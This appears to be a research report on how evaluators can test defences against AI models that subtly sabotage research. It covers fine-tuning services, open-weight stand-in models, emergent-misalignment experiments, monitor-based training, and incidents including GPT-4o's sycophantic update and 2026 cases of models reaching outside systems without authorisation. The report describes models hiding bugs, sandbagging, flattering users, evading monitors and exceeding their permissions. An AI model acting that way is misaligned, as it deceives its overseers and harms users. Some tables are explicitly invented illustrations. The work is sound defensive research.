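Google trains an adapter, and the customer can set its size to 1, 2, 4 or 8, or also 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. A developer might instead update all the weights, which could change how far the training generalizes. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first or only the last layers of open models, the carry-over from one field to another differed considerably. Adapters restrict training in a different way, and the size and direction of the error they introduce for a Gemini model are unknown. Repeating a job with several adapter sizes would at least show whether the result depends on adapter size.

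Google Cloud also suggests turning off or minimizing a tuned model's "thinking" (the reasoning it writes before answering), because supervised tuning teaches the model to answer without it. Reducing the thinking could remove sabotage that the model has to plan in writing, or add mistakes that only look like sabotage. An evaluator therefore needs to compare the tuned model with the untuned model at the same thinking setting. Otherwise, the evaluator may attribute an effect of less reasoning to the training data.

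#### The cost limit

Microsoft pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job once training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can resume it with no further cost limit, but an evaluator on a fixed budget may stop there. If a training step costs $100, a job with a simple monitor that adds $5 per step reaches the limit after about 47 steps, and a job with a better monitor that adds $100 per step reaches it after 25. Comparing the two models at the pause would fairly show what each achieves for $5,000, but it would understate the better monitor's effect per step.

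#### Tasks with no variation

OpenAI advises that reinforcement fine-tuning can't teach a model a task on which its success rate is 0 per cent. This limit would affect a control test if the model sabotaged every job of some rare kind, or deliberately failed every problem in a field. Training would then appear useless as a defence, even though a few supervised examples might work. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, a single supervised example was enough for a sandbagging model.

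For rare sabotage, a greater obstacle is that the model already scores close to the maximum. OpenAI also says the method won't help when a model already gets the maximum score, and Microsoft warns that rewards that are too sparse or too uniform give a weak learning signal. In a job that samples 10,000 answers, a model that sabotages 0.2 per cent of them produces about 20 acts of sabotage, and a monitor that catches 70 per cent of those flags about 14. An evaluator could therefore see no improvement only because the job was too short.

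Diffuse sabotage also conflicts with OpenAI's first recommendation, which is to use the method on tasks where experts working independently agree on the answer. Reviewers often can't agree whether a bug was deliberate. The evaluator can avoid this by having the grader penalise every bug, deliberate or not. Training may then reduce ordinary mistakes as well as sabotage, and the evaluator has to measure the two reductions separately.

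### What a successful test would tell an evaluator

Despite these limits, the service provides evidence that prompting cannot, because it trains a commercial model. It is best suited to comparisons in which every job uses the same model and settings. For example, an evaluator could train one copy on the monitor's scores and another on the same scores in shuffled order. Training in general removed several planted backdoors in the Llama experiments, and the second job would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect. Each treatment needs several runs because the same training can give different results by chance.

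An evaluator can also use the service to measure the error of substitutes for training, such as putting examples in the prompt. In the invented test of that method, about 45 per cent of the improvement in evaluation code carried over to data cleaning. Suppose the evaluator then trains the same model through a service, and sabotage falls from 20 to 3 per cent in evaluation code but only from 20 to 14 per cent in data cleaning. On the same logarithmic scale, about a fifth of the improvement has carried over. A forecast based on the prompt test would have put sabotage in data cleaning at about 9 per cent, which overstates the defence's effect. Repeating this on several models would show the typical size of the error.

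The result would still be a poor estimate of how well a developer's defence works on its newest model. By November 2026, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, and planned to remove GPT-5 from its own API on 11 December. A newer model may recognise tests more easily or store the relevant behaviours differently in its weights. The developer can also include the monitor's scores in the model's main training, while a customer can only train a finished model further.

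If training fails to reduce sabotage, the result is especially hard to interpret, because the grader, the adapter, the length of the fine-tuning run or the provider's settings could each be responsible. A success is more informative about the model the evaluator trained. If sabotage decreases on tasks unlike the training data, and independent judges confirm the decrease, then at least one practical training process has that effect on that model. To find out whether the developer's own process has the same effect on its current model, an evaluator would need access that ordinary customers do not have.

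## Do results on open-weight models carry over to frontier models?

Evaluators who can't train a developer's newest model can instead train an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can download, run and change it. They can test a defence on this model and hope that the closed frontier model would respond similarly. In experiments that gave the same training data to many models, the direction of the effect carried over more reliably than its size. Even the direction was unreliable when the test had little to do with the training data.

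### What an evaluator can do with the weights

A fine-tuning service makes many choices for its customers, while an evaluator who holds the weights chooses the data, the loss function, the size of each update and whether to apply a KL penalty. They can use any monitor as the grader, even a team of reviewers who need a week for each batch. They can also measure the harm during training directly by saving a checkpoint after every update and counting the acts of sabotage at each one.

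Repeating the training runs is just as important, because training involves chance. A number called the random seed fixes the chance elements, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of an adapter, so changing only the seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. Training on the monitor's scores, on shuffled scores and on unrelated work, with five seeds for each, would take 15 runs.

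With access to the weights, an evaluator can also compute gradients. The inner product of the gradients for sabotage in evaluation code and sabotage in data cleaning, which prompting can't reveal, helps predict how training against one affects the other. If it is positive, penalizing one should make the other rarer, at least over the first small steps. The evaluator can then train the model to test this prediction.

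### How far behind the best open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open model with the highest score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. Requiring a strictly higher score gives a lag of six months. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

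The strongest open model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but a model's lag grows by a day every day. An evaluator who began a three-month study on the release date would finish it with a model about five months behind.

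The gap between closed and open models looks larger on tests that developers haven't seen. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, revised its index so that 60 per cent of it is based on private questions or answers. The best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* has since reported a higher closed-model score, 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

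The gap between models also varies widely by kind of work, which an average doesn't show. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. But on a related test of scientific research tasks, it scored 34 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent. Sabotage of research would happen in research tasks, where Kimi is a weaker stand-in for a frontier model.

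In computer security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag between open and closed models at six to seven months in October. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short security tasks and one from seven months earlier on longer exercises. Diffuse sabotage, like the longer exercises, may depend on long sessions.

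All these figures compare what models can do, not how they respond to training. Two OLMo versions with the same arithmetic score responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning, so a short lag between open-weight and frontier models is at best indirect evidence that an open-weight model will respond to training as the frontier model would.

### What it costs to train one

Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only some of the weights, about 104 billion according to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The whole model takes up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight.

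Suppose an evaluator's graphics processors each have 192 gigabytes of memory. Eight could barely hold the compressed weights, and 30 could hold the two-byte version. Full fine-tuning with Adam needs much more memory, because the optimiser stores several running values for every weight. At 16 bytes per weight, a common rule of thumb, it takes about 45 terabytes, or 234 processors, not counting memory for the text the model is processing. Training an adapter avoids most of this extra memory because the optimiser stores nothing for the frozen weights, but the processors still have to hold those weights.

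Few evaluators own machines like that, but they can rent them. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, runs training on its own computers while the customer controls each step. Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a company profile, lists separate commands for computing gradients, updating the weights, sampling from the model and saving its state. Evaluators can therefore write their own loop for online training and keep the monitor outside the service. Customers can download their checkpoints, but Tinker trains only LoRA adapters. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by December 2025 the service could train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

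Training Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on Tinker costs $0.44 per million tokens from July 2026, according to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), a post on another cloud company's blog. Reading prompts and generating answers cost extra. Huynh estimates that, for small models, Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting the processors directly. Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* explains that the cost of a mixture-of-experts model is proportional to its active weights.

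For example, one pass of training on 10,000 jobs of 5,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens, would cost $22 for Qwen3-8B. If the price rises in proportion to the active weights, training a model with 104 billion of them would cost 13 times as much, or $286. Fifteen such runs would cost about $4,300, plus the cost of generating the work. Paying experts to judge whether the work contains sabotage could easily cost more.

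The choice of models is a tighter limit. In April 2026, the largest models on Tinker's list included Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model released that month, scored 159.4. This 11-point gap is larger than Epoch's average gap of 8, so a stand-in that is easy to train may lag further behind frontier models than the best open model does.

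Google also trains open models for its customers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists versions of Gemma, Qwen, Llama and GLM, some of which customers can fully fine-tune. Customers can start from their own checkpoint, keep up to ten intermediate versions and take the finished weights elsewhere. An evaluator could plant a fault in one job and try to remove it in the next. But the service offers only supervised training and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's answers), so it suits training on caught cases but not on a monitor's scores. Most of the models accept at most 8,192 tokens per example, far fewer than a long research session contains.

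### Giving the stand-in something to unlearn

An ordinary open model probably doesn't sabotage research, so the evaluator has to make it do so. The evaluator can instruct the model in every prompt to sabotage, for example by hiding a small bug in one job out of five, or fine-tune it on sabotaged work until it sabotages without being asked. Both methods can produce a stand-in that sabotages 20 per cent of its jobs, but the two stand-ins may need very different amounts of training to stop.

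An instructed model mainly has to learn to ignore the instruction. That may be easy if earlier safety training taught it to refuse similar instructions, or hard because nearly all its other training rewarded following instructions.

When the evaluator trains the sabotage in, how hard it is to remove depends on that training. Sabotage learned in a short round on a few similar examples may be easier to remove than sabotage learned across many kinds of ordinary work. In the Llama backdoor experiments, whether training on normal answers could remove the backdoor depended on the choice of optimiser.

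An evaluator can therefore make almost any defence look good or bad by its choice of stand-in model. To guard against this, it can build several versions that show the fault equally often before the defence is applied, some made by prompting and some by training, and report the results for all of them. If a defence works on every version, the conclusion depends less on how the fault was introduced. If the results differ widely, reporting the range is less misleading than reporting the average.

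### Emergent misalignment in different models

The best evidence on whether training effects carry over comes from work on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported this broad misbehaviour in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they selected to show the effect, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they fixed in advance. The choice of questions alone can change the rate more than threefold, so a comparison between models means little unless every model gets the same test.

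In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared GPT-4o with 12 open models. They trained two copies of each model, one on insecure code and one on secure code, using 5,400 examples and the same type and size of adapter. They gave every copy 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed this one with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code threatened to shoot the person. Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

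The size of the effect is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. The secure copy is the baseline because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the procedure with a second random seed for each open model.

| Model | Weights | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | About 200 billion (an outside estimate) | 2.38 overall | |
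| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | None | None |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect with both seeds, and Schreiber and Goldstein classed three more models as inconsistent. One small model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved in the opposite direction, with an average effect of −0.97. An evaluator who had picked one of the 12 models at random to stand in for GPT-4o would most likely have concluded that insecure code does no broad damage.

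By contrast, all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became significantly more misaligned on the same sentences. They suggest this is because medical advice about patient safety is closer than computer code to what the sentences test. They also cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time after medical training and never after training on insecure code.

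Differences between similar datasets are smaller. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on medical, financial or sports data, collecting eight answers to each of 168 questions unrelated to the training. The misalignment rates were 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent respectively.

#### Size, starting point and chance

Across the 13 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on code, the effect grew with the number of weights, with a correlation of 0.67, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The code trend also depends on a handful of models above 200 billion weights, two of which are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and on an estimate of GPT-4o's size. For medical advice, the correlation was 0.90. Testing only on small models may therefore understate the effect in larger ones. Other training effects may not grow with size. In the Llama replication,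 the planted backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller model.

The starting checkpoint matters too. DeepSeek-V3.1 has already had the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, while DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has not. The average effect was 3.74 in the assistant and 1.82 in the base version. Alignment scores also fell further in models that had higher scores before fine-tuning. This could be partly because those models had further to fall, and Schreiber and Goldstein caution that they may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. Frontier models get a lot of alignment training, so an equally capable stand-in with less of it could respond differently.

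The random seed changed the conclusion for some models. Llama-3.1-70B looked unaffected with one seed and lost two points with the other. If an effect appears in half of all runs, the chance of missing it is 1 in 2 with one run and about 1 in 32 with five.

The length of training can mislead an evaluator in the same way. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no broad misalignment for the first eight of 40 steps, although by then it had learned 93 per cent of the coding task. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. An evaluator who stopped training both models after eight steps would have called them immune. A defence's side effects may therefore not have appeared yet when the sabotage rate stops falling.

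Researchers have not settled how much the training schedule can affect alignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned. They also report that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. This might eventually let evaluators forecast those scores without training the model, but they would need access to the frontier model's internal activity.

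Choosing models that are easier to compare can make the results less relevant to frontier models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models from four families and excludes mixture-of-experts models because an adapter changes them differently. As a result, the Meta and Mistral models it uses are less capable than those companies' flagships. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, is also a mixture of experts, so results from such a comparison would need to carry over to it before anyone applied them to a closed model.

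### Direction, size and ranking

An evaluator may use a stand-in model to learn whether a defence reduces sabotage, by how much, or which of two defences works better. A stand-in that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

#### Whether the defence helps

In the medical experiment, every model changed in the same direction, but most open models didn't change at all with insecure code. Training on a monitor's scores for evaluation code will therefore probably reduce flagged sabotage in evaluation code in most models, because the training targets it directly. The effect on sabotage in data cleaning is more like the insecure code case, where one model's results were a poor guide to another's.

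One lesson from open models did carry over to GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein saw that broad misalignment appeared late in the open models' training, so they expected gentler training to prevent much of it. Because they couldn't choose among intermediate versions of GPT-4o, they cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of its default. The effect fell from 2.38 to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the coding task.

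This is encouraging, but most of the evidence on emergent misalignment concerns adding a fault, while a control protocol is meant to remove one. The most relevant result on removal is from Chen and colleagues, whose methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. All of those models were open, so it is untested whether the methods carry over to a closed frontier model.

#### How much it helps

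Effect sizes carried over poorly even among the clearly affected models. Qwen3-235B is the open model closest to GPT-4o's estimated size, but its average effect of 1.1 is less than half of GPT-4o's 2.38. DeepSeek-V3.1's effect is more than one and a half times GPT-4o's. An evaluator with only these two stand-ins could have predicted anything from about half to one and a half times the true effect, with no good reason to favor either estimate.

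An error of that size in the remaining sabotage rate would change the estimated harm after training by the same factor.

#### Which defence is better

An open-weight stand-in can show which of two defences works better on a frontier model even if its sabotage rates are far from the frontier model's. Suppose online training leaves the stand-in with a sabotage rate of 4 per cent, and training on confirmed cases leaves it with 6 per cent. If both rates are twice as high on the frontier model, they become 8 and 12 per cent, and online training is still better. The ranking can be wrong if the models differ in a way that favours one defence. For example, a more capable frontier model might learn a general lesson from a few confirmed cases, while the stand-in learned only to avoid those cases. Training on confirmed cases might then leave the frontier model with a rate of 3 per cent, while online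 training leaves it with 4 per cent, the same as the stand-in.

There appear to be no experiments that rank defences on both open models and a closed frontier model. The comparison of datasets gives a rough idea of whether a ranking would carry over. Medical advice affected more models than insecure code, and a difference that large would probably hold for another model. But medical and sports data gave rates of 26.8 and 27.3 per cent, a gap of seven answers out of 1,344, so another seed could easily reverse their order.

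An evaluator can at least check whether defences rank the same way across several open models. If two defences were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, a given one would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning on all five models tested. The models should come from different families, since two versions of Qwen may produce the same ranking for reasons that don't apply to Claude or GPT.

### Calibrating the cheaper substitutes

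Evaluators can also use open-weight models to estimate how wrong the other substitutes for training tend to be. They can select among samples or put examples in the prompt with any model, but they can compare the resulting forecast with real training only on a model they can train.

1. Choose several open models and give each a similar tendency to sabotage.
2. Run the substitute on each model, and write down the sabotage rate it predicts after training.
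3. Train each model with the actual defence, and measure the rate with the same judges and the same kinds of jobs.
4. Divide each trained rate by the predicted one.
5. Run the substitute on the closed model, and multiply its prediction by the range of ratios.

The figures in this example are invented.

| Open model | Predicted remaining rate | Rate after real training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
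| B | 4% | 9% | 2.25 |
| C | 3% | 4% | 1.3 |
| D | 5% | 12% | 2.4 |
| E | 6% | 8% | 1.3 |

The substitute underestimated the remaining rate every time, by factors of 1.3 to 2.4. If it predicts 3 per cent for a closed model, the calibrated estimate is roughly 4 to 7 per cent, assuming the closed model resembles the five models.

Even with that condition, the range is too narrow to treat as a limit. If the closed model were a sixth draw from the same population, its ratio would have a one in three chance of falling outside the range of the first five. Reducing that chance to one in ten would take 19 open models. If an evaluator instead assumes that the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent prediction interval for a sixth ratio runs from about 0.7 to 4.1, and the 3 per cent prediction becomes a range of about 2 to 12 per cent.

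The evaluator can also test the calibration by leaving out one model at a time. Without model D, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1.57, which raises the prediction for D from 5 per cent to 7.8 per cent. The true figure was 12 per cent. Without model E, the mean is 1.81 and the calibrated prediction for E is 10.9 per cent, while the true figure was 8 per cent. In this example, calibration removes the average bias but leaves individual errors of about a third.

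Some of the spread in the ratios comes from measurement error. A measured rate of 3 per cent in a test of 1,000 jobs means 30 bad acts, and the true rate could easily be 2 or 4 per cent. Differences between training runs add to the spread. Training with several seeds and running larger tests would narrow it, and whatever remained would reflect real differences between the models.

Ratios fail when the substitute detects nothing, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Afonin and colleagues, who put narrow bad examples into prompts instead of training on them. Medical and security examples caused broad misalignment in 2 to 17 per cent of answers, but insecure code caused none, even though training on insecure code does cause broad misalignment in some models, including GPT-4o. The ratio for medical examples wouldn't correct the forecast for code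 either, so each kind of sabotage needs its own calibration.

The choice of open models can completely hide a substitute's error. Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect of insecure code only above 200 billion weights. An evaluator who had calibrated a substitute on models of up to 32 billion, because they take less compute to train, might have seen almost no effect in the forecasts or in the trained models. The substitute would have looked accurate but could still have failed on GPT-4o. Evaluators should therefore include the largest models they can train in the calibration set, and plot the ratio against model ability and size to see whether it drifts.

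Evaluators can also check their forecasts on closed models that outsiders can train. For example, an evaluator could calibrate a substitute on open models, then test the corrected forecast on GPT-4.1 through a fine-tuning service. If the forecast holds, at least one closed model has behaved like the open ones. A failure would show that the range is too narrow before anyone relies on it for a model that outsiders can't train.

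### Are a few months close enough?

On the optimistic view, developers build and train open and closed models in much the same way. If the best open models reach a frontier score within three to six months, then a property that frontier models had last spring can probably be studied in open models by now. Low-stakes sabotage also doesn't require exceptional ability, because a model that can write ordinary research code can leave bugs in it. A clear result in one good stand-in is informative for questions such as whether training on a monitor's scores can ever teach a model to evade that monitor.

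The objection is that the feared property may appear only in the newest models. A frontier model might be the first to recognise tests reliably, or to plan sabotage around what the monitor can see. The insecure-code experiments are a weak precedent, since the effect was consistent only in the largest models tested. If the property does appear only in frontier models, an open-weight stand-in would lack it, and a copy planted in the stand-in might respond to training differently from the original.

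Frontier laboratories keep much of their data, graders and training environments secret, which would remain a problem even if open models lagged less. How a model responds to an update depends partly on its earlier training, as the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 illustrate. An open model could match Claude on every benchmark and still have been trained differently, so behaviours that depend on the same weights in one model may not do so in the other.

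The objection is strongest against precise numerical predictions. If a defence fails on several open-weight models that are good stand-ins for a frontier model, the developer has reason to doubt it and should have to explain why its own model would be different. Success on the same models makes the defence worth trying, but doesn't support a claim that sabotage in a particular frontier model will fall below 1 per cent.

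When open models reach the level of today's frontier, an evaluator can partly check the forecast it made from today's open models by repeating the experiment on the new ones. The result will come too late for the deployment in question, but repeating the check over a few generations would show whether the forecast errors are stable. If the ratio of actual to predicted sabotage has risen with each new open model, the evaluator should expect it to be higher still in a closed model that is months ahead.

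## What can outsiders learn when a developer retrains a model after an incident?

When a developer changes a released model in response to a failure, outsiders who can prompt both the old and new versions have a natural experiment, because they can compare the results of a change they didn't make. For a closed frontier model, this comparison is the most direct evidence about a post-incident update that outsiders can get with inference-only access. But developers rarely change one thing at a time, and they often replace the faulty version before outsiders have tested it properly.

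### Testing both snapshots

The evaluator chooses the prompts and the scoring rule before seeing any answers from the new snapshot. Some prompts reproduce the reported failure, and others test the same weakness in situations that nobody has published. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, similarly recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old cases and on a fresh set. The evaluator sends every prompt to both snapshots many times, because answers vary by chance. The tools, settings and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) should be the same for both, and the judges shouldn't know which snapshot wrote which answer.

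If the old snapshot is already gone, the evaluator has to use answers collected earlier. The judges may have become stricter since then, or the provider may have changed the software around its models. A comparison model that nobody updated helps to measure such shifts. These results are invented:

| Prompts | Updated model, March | Updated model, May | Comparison model, March | Comparison model, May |
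|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported failure | 30% | 2% | 12% | 10% |
| Related, unpublished | 24% | 14% | 11% | 9% |

On the reported failure, the updated model's failure rate fell by 28 percentage points and the comparison model's fell by 2, so the estimated effect of the update is 26 points. On the unpublished prompts, the same subtraction gives only 8 points. These estimates are right only if, without the update, the updated model's rate would have fallen by as much as the comparison model's did.

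*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeated a published test of chatbot behaviours such as sycophancy about two months after the original. Through the API, GPT-4o behaved much as before, but GPT-5's results had completely reversed. If the test itself had changed, GPT-4o's results would probably have moved too. That makes a change in GPT-5 or in how OpenAI served it more likely, although small differences between the two tests could still have affected one model more than the other.

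An overall failure rate can also hide changes that cancel out. *RADE* therefore measures drift between two versions as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g is the type of outcome for a request x, such as answering or refusing. If an update repairs 10 prompts out of 100 and breaks 10 others, the failure rate stays the same but D is 20 per cent. Chance alone produces some drift, though. A snapshot that fails every prompt 10 per cent of the time at random disagrees with itself on 18 per cent of prompts, so the evaluator should first compare two runs of the old snapshot.

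Chance can also make a useless update look effective. Suppose a model fails 5 per cent of the time on each of 1,000 prompts, both before and after an update. One run of the old snapshot yields about 50 failures. If the evaluator then tests the new snapshot on only those 50 prompts, it will see two or three failures and might conclude that the update cut the failure rate by 95 per cent. To avoid this, the evaluator also needs to rerun the old snapshot on those prompts.

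All this assumes the evaluator knows when the model changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months, comparing the probabilities of a single token from one day to the next. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints. When a provider hides the probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which several next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can alter which one it outputs. Both methods can show an evaluator when to run the full test again, though not whether a change was an improvement.

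### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.99 per cent. For a large number of trials n without a failure, this limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.2 per cent at that confidence level takes about 1,500 trials. A true rate of 1 per cent would still mean 1,000 acts of sabotage in the hypothetical deployment of 100,000 jobs.

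An updated model can complete 300 trials without a failure even if the update didn't help. If the old snapshot failed 0.5 per cent of the time, it would have a 22 per cent chance of doing the same. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an evaluator needs about 4,700 trials on each snapshot.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts make 300 trials, but if each prompt triggers the failure either every time or never, the evaluator has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the upper limit is 9.5 per cent. Repeated sampling improves the estimate for each prompt, but the evaluator can better estimate the failure rate across the model's work by using a wider range of prompts.

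### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in unusual detail.

#### The added reward

OpenAI trains these updates on example answers, then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

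Changes that look harmless individually can add up, as in this invented example. Suppose a balanced answer earns 0.30 more reward than a flattering one. The new feedback signal reduces this lead by 0.20, and another change reduces it by 0.15. With either change alone, training still favours the balanced answer, by 0.10 or 0.15. With both, it favours the flattering answer by 0.05. In the two-choice model from earlier, a gap of that size raises the rate of flattery from 20 to 80 per cent in about 260 steps.

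User feedback was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it was also biased, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and averaging over more users would not have removed that bias.

#### Why testing missed it

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

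The A/B test partly reused the signal OpenAI had just trained the model on, because it included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training teaches a model to earn approval through flattery, the model will score well on a test that counts approval. A developer makes the same mistake when it trains a model on a monitor's scores and then uses that monitor to measure how much sabotage remains. The expert testers had less data, but their judgement did not depend on the ratings.

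#### Returning to the older weights

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began replacing the new weights with the previous version of GPT-4o. The replacement took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

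Like any return to older weights, the rollback could not remove sycophancy that the previous version already had. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it was still testing new fixes after the rollback, including changes to its training methods.

Outsiders had less than three days after the release to test the faulty weights with their original system prompt. From Sunday night, ChatGPT ran the faulty weights with a different prompt, and during the rollback some users probably still had those weights while others had the earlier version. OpenAI did not say in either post whether it kept the new prompt. Comparing ChatGPT on 26 April with ChatGPT on 30 April would therefore measure the effect of the whole response to the incident, possibly including the prompt change.

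OpenAI published no rate of sycophancy for any of these versions, so outsiders can tell from its account that it restored the old weights, but not how much the behaviour decreased. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (*Clear-Eyed AI*, 2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown. He ran some himself in early May and called the results "extremely weird". In later tests of the chat interface, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The two models differ in too many ways to credit the improvement to any one change.

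#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected subtle effects, but it now promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. Outside evaluators could use these announcements to know when to test, but OpenAI did not promise to keep the previous version available for comparison.

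The case is an encouraging sign that a developer can undo a bad update quickly, but diffuse sabotage would be much harder to notice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the flattery was visible in ordinary conversations. An AI research assistant that hid a bug in one out of fifty scripts would not draw a flood of complaints within days.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published reports on models that had taken unauthorised actions during internal use or security tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* is about a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers a July incident in which models being tested accessed outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* responds to incidents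 in which Claude models reached real computer systems during outside tests.

| Report | Weights | Pause | New monitoring | Tighter containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks | Internal access to the model | A monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them | None listed |
| OpenAI, August | Quarantined the main model's weights; expanded alignment training for other models | Some training and research work | Wider monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions | Stronger isolation and fewer network connections |
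| Anthropic, August | Reported no retraining of the models involved | Outside security tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | A classifier that blocks suspicious actions in real time | Stronger isolation for high-risk tests |

#### OpenAI's long-running model

Of the three reports, only the July one describes retraining a model and then redeploying it. OpenAI says that training on instruction memory helped the model stay aligned through longer sessions, and that better results on tests built from the incidents led to safer behaviour in use. The report gives no figures for either claim.

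To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI acknowledges that a replay does not always reproduce the misbehaviour, partly because of chance. A replay can still measure the share of bad actions that the monitor catches. To measure the effect of the retraining, OpenAI would also have needed to run the old weights in the same situations and compare how often each version misbehaved.

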